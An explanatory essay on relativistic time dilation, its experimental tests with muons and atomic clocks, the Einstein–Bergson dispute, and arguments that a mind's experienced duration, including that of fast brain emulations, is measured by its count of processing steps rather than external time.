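# Relativistic Time Dilation as a Precedent for Tying Experienced Time to a Mind's Own Processes

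## External time, proper time and the count of a mind's own steps

Relativistic time dilation is the difference in elapsed time between two clocks that move differently or sit at different depths in a gravitational field. Albert Einstein derived the effect of motion in 1905, and experiments with clocks and unstable particles have since confirmed it. In the usual illustration, one twin stays on Earth while the other flies to a star and back at four-fifths of the speed of light. When they meet again, the twin at home has aged ten years and the traveller six.

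The twin case bears on how to measure the length of an experience. The traveller lives six years while ten pass at home, which raises the question of whether experienced time depends on a mind's own processes. If so, a mind whose processes ran a thousand times faster than a human's might live through a thousand hours in one hour, and an hour of pain in such a mind would be grave. The Oxford philosopher Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), starts from the common view that a pain is worse the longer it lasts, and asks which kind of duration matters. In relativity, the word "time" covers two quantities, and the twins differ in only one of them.

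### Time in a frame

To say when something happened, a physicist chooses a reference frame, which assigns a place and a time to every event. The time it assigns is external time, which physicists call coordinate time. One can picture the frame as a lattice of rulers and clocks at rest relative to one another. In an inertial frame, a body free of outside forces keeps a constant velocity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frequently Asked Questions about Time* notes that such frames exist only approximately and over limited regions, because gravity reaches everywhere. The approximation is good for a ship far from any star.

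In Newton's physics, time did not depend on the choice of frame. Every event had one date, and the length of a process was the date of its end minus the date of its beginning. Any two processes that shared a first and a last event therefore had to last equally long, as Lachièze-Rey (2018) points out in *In search of relativistic time*. The twins share a departure and a reunion, so on Newton's account they must be the same age when they meet again.

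Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, rejected absolute time by asking what it means to assign a time to an event. Saying that a train arrives at seven means that its arrival and a watch's hand pointing to seven are simultaneous. This is clear when the watch is on the platform, but timing a distant event requires a further rule. Einstein stipulated that light takes as long to travel from point A to point B as from B to A.

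In *Spacetime and the Relativity of Simultaneity*, the historian and philosopher of science Norton turns the rule into a procedure. An observer at the midpoint of a long platform sends a flash of light towards a mirror at each end. The flashes return together, so the observer concludes that they struck the mirrors at the same moment. A second observer, who sees the platform moving past, sees the rear mirror move towards its flash and the front mirror move away from the other. Light has the same speed for both observers, so the second concludes that the rear mirror was struck first. Neither is mistaken, because each frame divides spacetime into its own series of simultaneous moments and no division is the true one.

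Even at walking speed, relative motion affects which very distant events count as happening "now". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* gives an example from the physicist Roger Penrose, in which two friends pass in the street at about four kilometres an hour, one walking towards the Andromeda galaxy and the other away from it. Andromeda is about two million light years away, and the events there that count as "now" for the two friends are about five and three-quarter days apart.

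The relativity of simultaneity also explains how each of two observers can find the other's clock slow. In Norton's example, two travellers set their clocks to zero and fly apart at equal speeds. When either traveller's clock reads 4, that traveller reckons that the other's reads 3. The two judgements are consistent because the travellers disagree about which events are simultaneous.

A headache that lasts an hour by the sufferer's own watch lasts an hour and forty minutes in a frame in which the sufferer moves at four-fifths of the speed of light. The headache therefore has a length in external time only relative to a chosen frame, and no feature of the headache determines which frame to use.

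### Time along a path

A worldline is the path of an object through space and time: the whole series of places and moments it occupies. In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski defined a quantity that belongs to a worldline and comes out the same in every frame. Bacelar Valente (2013), in *The flow of time in the theory of relativity*, gives the definition. Take a very short stretch of the worldline. A frame assigns it a small lapse of external time, dt, and small distances dx, dy and dz. Another frame will assign different values to all four, but both frames agree on the combination

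c²dτ² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

where c is the speed of light. The distance covered divided by dt is the object's speed v. Dividing through by c² and taking the square root gives dτ = √(1 − v²/c²) dt, and adding up the short stretches gives the proper time of the whole path:

τ = ∫ √(1 − v²/c²) dt

Distance enters with a minus sign, so the farther an object travels in a given external time, the less proper time its worldline contains. If the object is at rest in the chosen frame, v is zero and the two kinds of time agree. At the speed of an airliner, the factor under the integral is less than 1 by under one part in a trillion. It is 0.6 at 80 per cent of the speed of light and 0.5 at 86.6 per cent.

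This form of the formula leaves out gravity, which also affects proper time. If two clocks are separated, with one kept at sea level and the other on a mountain, the lower clock will have recorded slightly less proper time when they are brought back together. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, attributes this difference to the shape of spacetime, and proper time is still the length of a clock's path through it.

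Proper time is also what a good clock measures. Norton, in *Spacetime, Tachyons, Twins and Clocks*, compares a wristwatch to a car's odometer. An odometer registers the length of the road the car has driven, and a watch registers the length of its wearer's worldline. The comparison assumes an ideal clock, whose ticks are evenly spaced in proper time however it moves. Real clocks fall short of this. A pendulum clock, for example, stops in a ship that coasts with its engines off, because the swing depends on weight. An ideal clock's rate at any instant depends only on its speed at that instant, not on other features of its motion, such as how hard the ship is turning. Physicists call this the clock hypothesis, though the chapter *Minkowski’s Proper Time and the Status of the Clock Hypothesis* argues that it is not an independent hypothesis.

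Proper time applies to a person as well as to their watch. Lachièze-Rey treats it as a fundamental assumption of relativity that a person's heartbeat and the time they need for a mental calculation follow their proper time. He also warns against saying that one person's proper time flows faster or slower than another's. The warning matters because "moving clocks run slow" suggests a fault in the clock. An ideal clock ticks once per second of proper time on any worldline, but worldlines differ in how many such seconds they contain.

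### The twins

The star in the twins' case is four light years away. If we treat the ship as reaching full speed and turning round instantly, each leg takes 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 years in the Earth's frame, so the traveller is away for ten. The factor is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, and the ship's clock records 0.6 × 10 = 6 years. Minkowski's combination gives the same total, since five years of external time and four light years of distance on each leg give √(25 − 16) = 3 years of proper time.

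The crew calculate the same figure differently. In the ship's rest frame on the way out, the distance between Earth and the star shrinks to 2.4 light years, and the star, moving at 0.8 of the speed of light, covers it in three years. The return takes another three years. Everyone agrees that the clocks will read ten and six years when the twins reunite.

The twin at home stays at rest in one inertial frame throughout, while the traveller is at rest in one frame on the way out and in a different one on the way back. An accelerometer on board registers the change. Because the twins' situations differ in this way, the fact that the Earth recedes and comes back as seen from the ship doesn't imply that the twin at home should be the younger.

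Following the traveller's own reckoning shows where the missing years go. During the outward leg, the ship's frame has the Earth's clock running at 0.6 of the rate of the ship's, so just before the turn 1.8 years have passed at home. The homeward leg adds another 1.8. That makes 3.6 years, and the other 6.4 come in at the turn. In the outbound frame, the moment at home that is simultaneous with the turn falls 1.8 years after departure; in the inbound frame it falls 8.2 years after departure. Nothing peculiar happens on Earth in between. The traveller has exchanged one way of slicing spacetime for another. (What each twin would see through a telescope is a separate matter, since light takes time to arrive.)

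A version with three clocks and no acceleration shows that the difference in the twins' ages comes from the lengths of their paths through spacetime, not from the traveller's acceleration at the turn. An outbound ship coasts past the Earth, setting its clock to zero. At the star it meets a second ship coasting the other way, which copies its reading. When the second ship passes the Earth, its clock reads six years and the Earth's reads ten. No single person lives through the six years in this version, which is a reason to keep the twins when discussing experience. Norton explains the result geometrically. A straight line is the shortest path between two points in ordinary space, but in the flat spacetime of special relativity the straight worldline between two events has the *greatest* proper time. The twin who stayed at home follows that worldline.

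### Counting steps

The formula for τ doesn't refer to anything that happens inside the traveller. Six years of proper time pass for a person who is awake, for one in a coma and for a rock. Someone who thinks lived time depends on mental activity will want a different quantity to measure it.

One candidate is the process count, the number of steps a mind's own processes take during an experience. It is an open question what counts as a step. It might be the firing of a nerve cell, a cycle of a computer's processor, or a single frame of perception, if perception comes in frames. The process rate is the number of steps per unit of proper time. Running a program on a faster machine raises the program's process rate, even if the machine stays at rest.

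That possibility makes the process count interesting. An emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, and philosophers who discuss emulations usually assume for argument's sake that they would be conscious. In Mogensen's example, tiny probes record all the neural activity of a woman named Simone, down to the molecules, from her birth to her death. People then use the recordings to simulate her nervous system several times, changing only the clock speed of the hardware, so that some runs take decades and others less than an hour. Every run performs the same computations in the same order and, if emulations are conscious, produces the same experiences.

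The process count is the same for each of these runs, while the proper time ranges from under an hour to a lifetime. Such speeds are plausible as far as the hardware goes, since electronic circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than nerve cells. Mogensen allows that a digital emulation could conceivably fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours.

### How long it feels and how long it seems to have been

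Felt duration is how long an experience feels while someone is having it, and judged duration is how long that person believes it lasted. Someone who watches the clock while waiting for a kettle can correctly judge that three minutes have passed, even though the wait felt long.

Experiments on ordinary listeners suggest that feeling time pass quickly or slowly is different from judging how long something lasts. In studies by the psychologists Sylvie Droit-Volet and John Wearden that Mogensen cites, people's reports of how fast time passed had no relation to their estimates of a tone's length for tones of up to half a minute, though a relation did appear at longer durations. Such reports are hard to interpret, however. Wearden and other colleagues suspect that many people who say time flew looked at a clock and found it later than they thought, without having felt any speed during the event.

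Judged duration seems to be the wrong measure of how bad a pain is. Mogensen imagines a woman who is in pain for six minutes but believes, before, during and ever afterwards, that it lasts no more than five. Her mistake does not make her any better off. Felt duration is a more serious candidate, but it is hard to compare across minds. When people say that time drags, they are comparing it with how time usually passes for them. An emulation that had always run at a thousand times human speed would have no slower past to compare with, so time would presumably seem to it to pass at the normal rate. The travelling twin would also notice nothing odd, because the twin's watch, pulse and thoughts all stay in step with one another. So if a fast mind does feel more time in an hour than a slow one, asking it whether time is dragging will not reveal the difference.

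### Three measures and three positions

Three quantities might give the length of an experience: the external time it takes in some chosen frame, the proper time that passes during it, and the process count. The table gives each one for the twins, assuming that both their brains work at the ordinary human rate by their own watches, and for an emulation that runs for an hour at a thousand times the speed of the original brain. It lists process counts as the time an ordinary brain would need for the same steps.

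| | External time (Earth's frame) | Proper time | Process count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin at home | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years' worth |
| Twin on the ship | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years' worth |
| Fast emulation on Earth | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1,000 hours' worth |

When the length of an experience matters, as in weighing a pain, the last column gives that length on the process-count view and the middle column gives it on the proper-time view. Felt duration has no column because its relation to the other quantities is part of the dispute. Many people who favour counting steps expect felt duration to follow the count, but that is a claim about minds, not part of the definition.

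Writers disagree about whether the twin case helps decide between proper time and process count as the measure of experience. Some hold that relativity favours process count, because physics has already replaced a single time for everyone with a separate time for each traveller, and measuring a mind's experience by its own steps continues in the same direction. Defenders of proper time reply that a traveller's own time is still the time on a clock, and that this clock gives any experience an objective length on which all observers agree. Others hold only that relativity rules out a single external time as the measure of experience, and that it does not favour either proper time or process count.

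## What clocks, particles and travellers show about lived time

Nobody has made the twins' journey, so the figures of ten and six years come from a formula. Physicists have tested that formula on unstable particles, on atomic clocks in airliners and on pairs of clocks at different heights, and the results agree with relativity within measurement error. Because these tests concern only clocks and particles, the claim that a fast traveller lives through less time needs two further premises, one from physics and one from outside it.

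### Muons in a storage ring

A muon resembles an electron but is about two hundred times heavier, and it decays spontaneously. Any one muon decays at a random moment, but a large group shrinks predictably. After a time t, the share left is e^(−t/T), where T is the mean lifetime, so a group of muons can serve as a clock. For muons at rest, T is about 2.2 microseconds (millionths of a second). For moving muons, relativity predicts a mean lifetime in the laboratory's frame that is γ times as long, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), the inverse of the factor in the formula for proper time.

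Bailey, Borer and colleagues (1977), in *Measurements of relativistic time dilatation for positive and negative muons*, tested this at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. They kept muons circling in a ring at about 99.94 per cent of the speed of light, where the dilation factor, γ, is 29.33. Muons at rest live for 2.197 microseconds on average, so their predicted lifetime at that speed is 64.44 microseconds. The positive muons lived for an average of 64.419 ± 0.058 microseconds, and the measured dilation factor agreed with Einstein's to within two parts in a thousand. The ring was 14 metres across, so an average muon completed about 440 laps before it decayed, compared with the 15 or so it would have completed without time dilation.

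Bailey and colleagues tested the formula only with positive muons. Negative muons are harder to time at rest because atomic nuclei capture them. For these, the researchers assumed that relativity was correct and calculated a lifetime at rest of 2.1948 microseconds from the lifetime in flight of 64.368 microseconds.

The ring also tests the clock hypothesis, the assumption that acceleration itself does not alter an ideal clock's rate. Experiments on clocks in steady straight-line motion cannot test this, because those clocks do not accelerate. A muon in the ring moves at constant speed but continually accelerates towards the centre. In the muon's momentary rest frame, this acceleration is about 10¹⁸ times the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface. If acceleration had its own effect, the muon's lifetime in the ring would differ from γ times its lifetime at rest. Measurements show no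 such difference at a precision of two parts in a thousand.

This matters for the twins because the traveller has to turn round. But the hypothesis concerns ideal clocks, and a muon is nearly ideal because it has no known parts for acceleration to disturb. A person is a much worse clock in this respect. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can black out as blood drains from the brain. The turn then changes what the pilot's brain does in each second of proper time, but the formula still gives the correct number of seconds.

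### Clocks on airliners

Hafele and Keating (1972) came closer to the twins' case than the muon experiment, in which no twin stayed behind to meet the muons again. In October 1971 they flew four caesium atomic clocks round the world on commercial flights, first eastward and then westward, and compared them with the time scale of the US Naval Observatory in Washington before and after each trip.

The direction of flight matters because the Earth turns. In a frame that does not rotate with the planet, a clock on the ground in Washington is already moving east. An aircraft flying east moves faster than that clock, so its clocks should lose time. One flying west moves more slowly, so its clocks should gain time. If speed were the only influence, the loss and the gain would be similar in size. LibreTexts' *Experimental Tests of the Nature of Time* points out that they were not, which shows that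 there is a second effect. Clocks run faster at altitude, whichever direction they fly.

Relativity predicted that the clocks would lose 40 ± 23 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on the eastward trip and gain 275 ± 21 on the westward trip. Hafele and Keating measured a loss of 59 ± 10 and a gain of 273 ± 7. The four clocks agreed well with one another, losing between 51 and 74 nanoseconds eastward and gaining between 266 and 284 westward.

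Those values depend on a correction for changes in the clocks' own rates. Two caesium clocks side by side could drift apart by as much as a microsecond a day, roughly ten times the effect Hafele and Keating were looking for, and each clock sometimes changed its rate without warning. They compared the four clocks with one another throughout the flights. If one clock shifted against the other three at the same moment, its rate had changed. Relativity affects all four clocks alike, so its effect does not show up in these comparisons and the correction does not remove it.

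A cruder analysis, which assumed one change of rate halfway through each trip, gave an eastward loss of 66 nanoseconds and a westward gain of 205. The choice of method changed the westward figure by 68 nanoseconds, far more than its quoted error. The eastward prediction was uncertain by more than half its size. The flights established the direction of both shifts more firmly than their amounts, which have since been tested much better with later clocks.

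Hafele and Keating wrote that the clocks on the eastward trip "aged slower". The same should be true of everyone on board, including the two escorts the airlines sent with the clocks. None of them could have noticed the difference, because a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, more than three thousand times the larger of the two shifts.

### Height, on the ground and in orbit

Newer clocks count the oscillations of light instead of microwaves, which divides time much more finely. In 2010 physicists in Boulder, Colorado, compared two such optical clocks, each based on a single aluminium ion, over 75 metres of optical fibre. They made one ion oscillate with an electric field and could detect its clock slowing at speeds below ten metres per second, about the pace of a cyclist. Like the travelling twin in the twin paradox, the ion left and returned, but it made 59 million round trips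 a second. Its acceleration reached hundreds of millions of times that of gravity, yet the slowing matched a formula that contains only speed.

They then raised one clock by 33 centimetres. Near the ground, a clock higher by h should run faster by the fraction gh/c², where g is the acceleration of gravity. For 33 centimetres, that is 3.6 parts in 10¹⁷. They measured 4.1 ± 1.6 parts in 10¹⁷, which agrees with the prediction, but only loosely, since it would fit any height between about 22 and 52 centimetres. Space Daily's *Time really does run faster for your head than for your feet* (2026) reports that by 2022 physicists at JILA, a research institute also in Boulder, had detected the effect over about a millimetre.

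*Test of gravitational redshift by optical clocks at different latitudes* (Nosske, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most precise test on the ground of gravitational redshift, the effect of gravity on clock rates. The researchers moved a transportable strontium clock from Braunschweig in northern Germany to Garching near Munich, about 400 metres higher and four degrees further south. They compared it through 940 kilometres of fibre with an ytterbium clock that stayed in Braunschweig.

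Two effects partly cancel in this comparison. The clock at Garching is farther from the Earth's centre, and its higher gravitational potential speeds it up by about 1.27 parts in 10¹³. It is also farther from the Earth's axis, so it moves faster as the planet rotates, which slows it by about 0.83 parts in 10¹³. The predicted net gain was 436,607 ± 35 parts in 10¹⁹, and the measured gain was 436,661 ± 47. The difference of 54 is within the combined uncertainty. A person in Garching therefore ages about 1.4 microseconds more per year than one in Braunschweig.

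Clocks in orbit can measure the gravitational redshift more precisely because gravity differs more between them and the ground. Atomic clocks on Galileo navigation satellites still hold the record. They confirmed the redshift to 2.5 parts in 100,000, compared with 4.6 for Nosske and colleagues. The European Space Agency hopes to improve on both with the Atomic Clock Ensemble in Space, whose main clock, PHARAO, uses laser-cooled caesium atoms. According to ESA's *ACES*, a robotic arm attached the instrument to the outside of the International Space Station in April 2025. Lilley's *ACES*, a set of slides on first results from the mission's team, gives the target as one part in a million.

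Progress has been slow. According to the slides, the second clock on board, a hydrogen maser, is not working, and reaching the target will take many more measurement runs. According to *PHARAO*, an October 2026 notice from the French space agency CNES, engineers finished testing the main clock in orbit in June 2026, after six months of adjustments and eight of comparison with clocks on the ground. The mission had produced no test of relativity by that autumn. *Determination of Physical Height Differences from Time Transfer via the ACES Mission*, a September 2026 study, still relied on simulated observations because operational data were not available.

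### The step from clocks to people

Like its clocks, the station's crew should age about 25 microseconds less per day than people on the ground, because the slowing from its orbital speed of about 7.7 kilometres a second outweighs the gain from its height. Over six months that adds up to four or five milliseconds. Numerama's *Sophie Adenot reviendra de l'ISS légèrement plus jeune* (2026) therefore predicted that the French astronaut Sophie Adenot would come home slightly younger than if she had stayed on Earth.

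Physicists calculate such figures for astronauts from the speed and height of the orbit. They do not measure the difference in the astronaut's body, and no experiment has measured experience under time dilation. None could at present speeds, because nobody can tell whether six months felt five milliseconds shorter than they otherwise would have.

The belief that the travelling twin lives through six years therefore rests on an inference, which needs two premises:

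1. All the brain's processes obey the same relativistic laws as clocks do.
2. Experience depends on those processes.

The first premise has strong support, although nobody has tested it on a brain. If it were false, a ship's clocks could run at 0.6 of their normal rate, as measured in the Earth's frame, while the crew's brains carried on as before. The crew would then notice that their watches ran slow compared with their thoughts, and they could work out their speed from the size of the mismatch without looking outside. That contradicts the principle of relativity, which holds that the laws of physics take the same form in every inertial frame, so that no experiment inside a steadily moving ship can reveal its speed. Exempting the brain would therefore mean giving up the principle.

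The variety of clocks in these experiments also supports the view that time dilation applies to experienced time. Muons decay through the weak nuclear force, caesium clocks use microwaves, and aluminium, strontium and ytterbium clocks use light. These mechanisms have little in common, yet they all follow the same time dilation formula. The brain's chemical and electrical processes depend on the same electromagnetic forces that set the frequencies of atomic clocks, so it would be odd if they alone did not follow it.

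If the first premise is true, a healthy traveller's process rate stays at the ordinary human value. (Strictly, a brain has no single proper time. The top of an upright person's brain is higher than the bottom, and over eighty years it gains about forty nanoseconds on it. For present purposes a brain may count as a single clock.)

Even a complete description of the traveller's neurons supports a conclusion about the traveller's experience only if we add the second premise, which is not part of relativity. Kügler (2020), in *What Bergson should have said about special relativity*, notes in passing that physicists mention observers as a teaching device and that the theory would hold equally well in a world without sentient beings. There are good reasons outside relativity to accept the second premise. General anaesthetics change the brain's activity and experience stops, and damage to particular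 regions takes away particular kinds of experience. Most people who write about the twins take these reasons for granted.

Suppose someone denies that experienced time depends on brain processes, and holds instead that a mind keeps pace with Earth time whatever its brain is doing. On this view, the travelling twin has ten years of experience while the brain does six years' work. The twin would report six years on either view, because speech and memory are brain processes and, by the first premise, stay in step with the ship's clock. So even a real voyage at four-fifths of the speed of light, with a truthful passenger, would directly test only the first premise. The passenger's report would be evidence about experience only for someone who already accepted a link between experience and the processes that produce reports.

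This limits the use of time dilation as a precedent. Citing the traveller's shorter life to show that experienced time depends on a mind's own processes is circular, because the conclusion that the life is shorter already assumes that dependence. Granting the dependence also doesn't settle whether steps or seconds measure an experience's length, since both fall in the same proportion for the traveller.

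### Bergson's dissent

The French philosopher Henri Bergson denied that the traveller lives through less time. He and Einstein met in 1922 at a lecture Einstein gave in Paris. In their exchange, according to Physics World's *Confused by the twin paradox*, Bergson accepted that relativity might be complete as a mathematical theory, but argued that it depends on duration, the experience of time itself, which cannot be measured and makes clock time possible. Einstein dismissed this duration as "psychological". Bergson set out his case at length that year in *Durée et simultanéité* (*Duration and Simultaneity*).

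In Bergson's version of the twin case, Peter stays on Earth for two hundred years while Paul travels in a projectile. In the passages Kügler quotes, Bergson calls a time real if a real physicist measures it, and imaginary if the physicist only pictures someone else measuring it. Peter calculates that Paul's clock is running slow. Paul, sitting next to that clock, notices no slowing, and calculates that Peter's clock is running slow. Neither man lives through the slowed time that the other assigns to him. Bergson concludes that this slowed time is a fiction and that there is only one real duration, so Peter and Paul have "gone through the same duration and aged equally".

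Much of Bergson's description is right and has a basis in the physics. Kügler identifies Bergson's real time with proper time and his imaginary time with external time. No single clock measures external time for distant events. Lachièze-Rey similarly distinguishes the proper duration of a process, which is measured, from a difference in dates, which depends on an arbitrary choice. Bergson's description is hard to fault for two travellers who fly apart at a steady speed and never meet again. Each lives through time at the ordinary rate, and the slowness appears only when their times are compared.

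Bergson's mistake was to conclude that the two men age equally. When Paul comes home, they can put their clocks side by side and compare them without assigning a time to a distant event or imagining another physicist. Both clocks are real and have had a real person beside them throughout, so both readings are real by Bergson's own standard. The symmetry between the two men ended when Paul turned round, and under relativity the readings are unequal. Kügler attributes the error to Bergson's refusal to give this calculation any physical meaning.

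In 1922 the answer was still theoretical, since direct tests of time dilation came later. The 1971 flights carried real clocks, with people beside them, and brought them back to be compared with clocks that had stayed behind. The times differed, and Hafele and Keating concluded that there was little basis for further argument about "whether clocks will indicate the same time after a round trip".

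A defender of Bergson could concede that the clocks differ but say that the lived durations do not. This gives up the second premise, and it fits badly with the rest of what Bergson wrote. He accepted that the motion of a clock's hands can keep pace with a physicist's inner flow of time and measure it. He also said that the two men *aged* equally, and a body's ageing is a physical process like any other. Kügler traces Bergson's confidence to his method of trusting an intuition that extends one's own consciousness to the whole universe. Bergson also took the common-sense belief in one time for everything as support for his result.

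Later commentators agree that Bergson made an error but disagree about how much of his view survives it. Savitt (2020), in *What Bergson Should have said to Einstein*, thinks Bergson could have kept his central belief that time is succession, since events succeed one another along each twin's worldline. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks had already worked out a view of this kind, which Bacelar Valente develops. Dieks gives every worldline its own "now" and its own flow of time, with no universal present. He argues that this is enough to account for experience, because what we observe at a given place doesn't depend on which distant events we treat as simultaneous with it. On this view, Bergson could have said that Paul's six years, or however many the journey takes him, are as fully lived as Peter's two hundred.

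Vinck (2026), in *Revisiting the Einstein-Bergson debate*, complains that Kügler and Savitt assume from the start that Bergson was wrong and judge him within an analytical framework he rejected. Vinck concedes that Bergson was mistaken about the twins but defends a narrower claim, that nobody can directly experience time dilation. That claim seems correct, because dilation is a relation between two worldlines and a person's experience belongs to only one.

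## The case that relativity favours counting a mind's own steps

One argument for the process-count view starts from the fact that external time depends on the choice of frame, whereas the badness of a pain presumably does not. This argument doesn't have to rely on the travelling twin's shorter life. A user called DanielLC made it in October 2011, in a thread on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. In the thread's opening post, *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) quoted a passage about a program that thinks a thousand times faster than a person and asked whether the speed of feeling also differs between animal species.

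### The thousandfold upload

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) describes an "upload", or brain emulation, running on hardware that makes it a thousand times as fast as the original brain. The world it sees through a video camera therefore seems to have slowed down by the same factor. The upload can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while a dropped coffee mug is falling. One second on the clock corresponds to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, of what the chapter calls subjective time.

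Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what this would mean for punishment and for the relief of pain. Suppose a court sentences the upload to four years in prison. If the term is measured in clock time, the upload serves four thousand subjective years, but if it is measured in subjective time, the upload is free in about a day and a half. Now suppose that a fast AI and a human are both in pain and a helper can reach only one of them immediately. Each second of delay adds 17 minutes of subjective pain for the AI, which looks like a reason to help it first.

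Subjective time in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's sense is close to a process count, with steps well below the level of whole thoughts. It is different from an impression of how fast time is passing. They give the example of a stimulant that makes a person's thoughts race. The drug makes the brain flick from one thought to the next more often, but the brain's basic computations probably run at about their usual speed. The person therefore has more thoughts without having more subjective time.

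Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give a formula: the subjective duration of an experience is wall-clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. If the speed varies, the product becomes a sum over short stretches of proper time τ. With r as the process rate, the process count is

N = ∫ r dτ

Running a computation at twice the rate for half the time leaves the number of steps, N, unchanged. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly propose that the same computation, run in half the time, generates the same quantity and quality of experience, though they offer this tentatively and do not officially endorse it.

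Bostrom and Yudkowsky were also cautious, writing that they formulate their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time "but do not argue for" it. The principle holds that when an experience's duration has basic moral significance, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". DanielLC's post, a day after the thread opened, offered an argument from physics.

### From frames to steps

DanielLC asked what happens if an AI runs faster than a human in one frame but slower in another. This can occur. Put a program that runs at 1.2 times human speed on a ship passing the Earth at four-fifths of the speed of light. In the Earth's frame, everything on the ship slows to 0.6 of its normal rate, so the program runs at 0.72 of the speed of a human on Earth. In the ship's frame, the human is the one who slows to 0.6, and the program runs twice as fast as the human. (For the thousandfold upload, the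 order reverses only if the ship's speed is within about one part in two million of the speed of light.)

DanielLC wrote that the totals come out the same in every frame if subjective time is what matters, but depend on the frame if "objective" time matters. For example, a patient on Earth has a headache that lasts 80 minutes by the patient's watch, and an emulation on the ship, running at twice human speed, has one that lasts 60 minutes by the ship's clock. A doctor who could have prevented only one wants to have prevented the longer.

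In the Earth's frame, the patient's headache lasts 80 minutes and the emulation's lasts 100. In the ship's frame, the patient's lasts 133 minutes and the emulation's lasts 60. So the doctor should have treated the emulation according to the Earth's frame and the patient according to the ship's, and relativity gives no reason to prefer either frame. The process counts are the same in every frame, at 80 minutes' worth of ordinary human steps for the patient and 120 minutes' worth for the emulation.

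DanielLC put his case in three sentences. With the missing premises filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, a pain is worse the longer it lasts.
2. How bad a pain is does not depend on the frame in which someone describes it.
3. So the length that makes a pain worse must be the same in every frame.
4. The external time that a pain fills differs from frame to frame.
5. So external time is not the length that makes a pain worse.
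6. The process count of a pain is the same in every frame.
7. No other plausible measure of a pain's length is the same in every frame.
8. So the length that makes a pain worse is its process count.

Premises 4 and 6 come from DanielLC. The argument also needs premises 2 and 7, which he did not state. Tomasik agreed with DanielLC's conclusion but replied that relativity was a separate matter from the comparison between AIs and humans.

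### Why every observer counts the same steps

However a mind's steps are defined, each one happens at a particular place and time. Changing the reference frame gives each step a new position and time but doesn't add, remove or merge any steps. Similarly, redrawing the grid on a map changes the towns' coordinates but not the number of towns.

The muons in CERN's storage ring are a physical example. The number of times a muon passes a given point on the ring is the same in every reference frame, even though the time its laps take depends on the frame.

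The formula for N gives the same result. In a frame where the mind is moving, its steps come at the slower rate r/γ per unit of external time, where γ is the dilation factor. The experience also lasts γ times as long in external time as in proper time. The two factors cancel, so the count is the same as in the mind's own rest frame.

An emulation's steps can take place on machines far apart. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, but they agree on how many steps each machine performs, and therefore on the total. They also agree on the order of any two steps when one uses the result of the other, because a signal has to carry that result between machines no faster than light, and it leaves before it arrives in every frame. If two steps are too far apart for light to have passed between them, neither can affect the other, so the program's results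 do not depend on which came first.

Observers can disagree about how far a computation has got at a given moment. Suppose two machines stand a light-minute apart, start together in their own rest frame and perform a thousand steps a second each. When the nearer machine finishes its millionth step, an observer at rest with them judges that the other has just finished its millionth too. An observer flying along the line between them at 0.6 of the speed of light judges the other machine to be 36,000 steps ahead or behind, depending on the direction of flight. A count is therefore the same for everyone only if particular steps mark the beginning and end of the pain. A count of all the steps performed between noon and one o'clock would depend on the observer's frame of reference.

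Running a mind on several machines at once also raises the question of whether more computations in parallel make an experience count for more, if more computations in series do. DanielLC noticed this question in the same post, and thought that a brain with twice as many neurons, firing just as often, would generate twice as much utility. Tomasik thought extra neurons would matter only if they added to conscious feeling.

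One could count every step on every machine, or only the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Doubling the neurons doubles the total but may not lengthen the chain. The chain seems closer to what people mean by a length, and the total closer to an amount. Which steps feed into which is the same in every reference frame, so both counts are too, and relativity does not help to choose between them.

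### Giving up frame-independence

Someone could resist the argument by denying that a pain is equally bad in every reference frame. *Utilitarianism and relativity realism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to this position. In its example, two people who are in comas but conscious receive brain implants. Ten minutes later, one implant starts to give a burst of euphoria every second, and the other a burst of discomfort. The bursts are matched in strength so that, when the two people are side by side, they cancel out and leave the world no better or worse.

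Now suppose the two people are on spaceships flying in opposite directions, and get their implants as the ships pass. The ships are so fast that each person's clock runs at half speed in the other's frame. In the frame of the person with the pleasant implant, the discomfort starts ten minutes after the euphoria and comes only every other second, so fitting the pair of implants looks like an improvement. In the other person's frame, the same reasoning makes it look like a change for the worse. The post concludes that the only decent way out is to suppose that one frame is the true one, even though no experiment could identify it.

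That is a large concession, and it achieves little. If nobody can find out which frame is the true one, nobody can tell whether the implants did good or harm. Several of the post's commenters preferred to keep relativity and change the ethics. One wrote that a measure of utility should be Lorentz-invariant, meaning it has the same value in every inertial frame. Another suggested that we care about how many bursts occur, not how often, and that the number is the same in all frames.

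Counting the bursts settles the disagreement about rates, but observers can still disagree about dates. This matters because the post also assumes that an improvement is better the sooner it comes, and for events on distant ships "sooner" depends on the frame. If each implant fires a million times and dates don't matter, the two balance in every frame. A supporter of the process-count view therefore has to stop preferring earlier happiness to later, at least when comparing people who are far apart. The post objects that, in a universe that lasts for ever, this seems to make a permanent improvement now no better than the same improvement ten centuries later. The difficulty is real, but it comes from adding up infinite totals and would arise in Newton's physics too.

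Another commenter proposed that each of us judge the world in our own frame, since that is where we act. In the headache example, a doctor on Earth and a doctor on the ship would then choose different patients, although they agree on every frame-independent fact about both headaches. Doctors concerned for the patients themselves should choose the same one. The premise that badness is frame-independent seems secure, as does the conclusion that external time is the wrong measure.

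### Lewis's personal time

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) had already described a kind of time that belongs to one subject and follows that subject's own processes. He wanted to show that some science-fiction stories about time travel are consistent. In such a story, a traveller's journey takes an hour but ends a century after it began, or a century before. Lewis asks how two unequal amounts of time can separate the same two events, departure and arrival.

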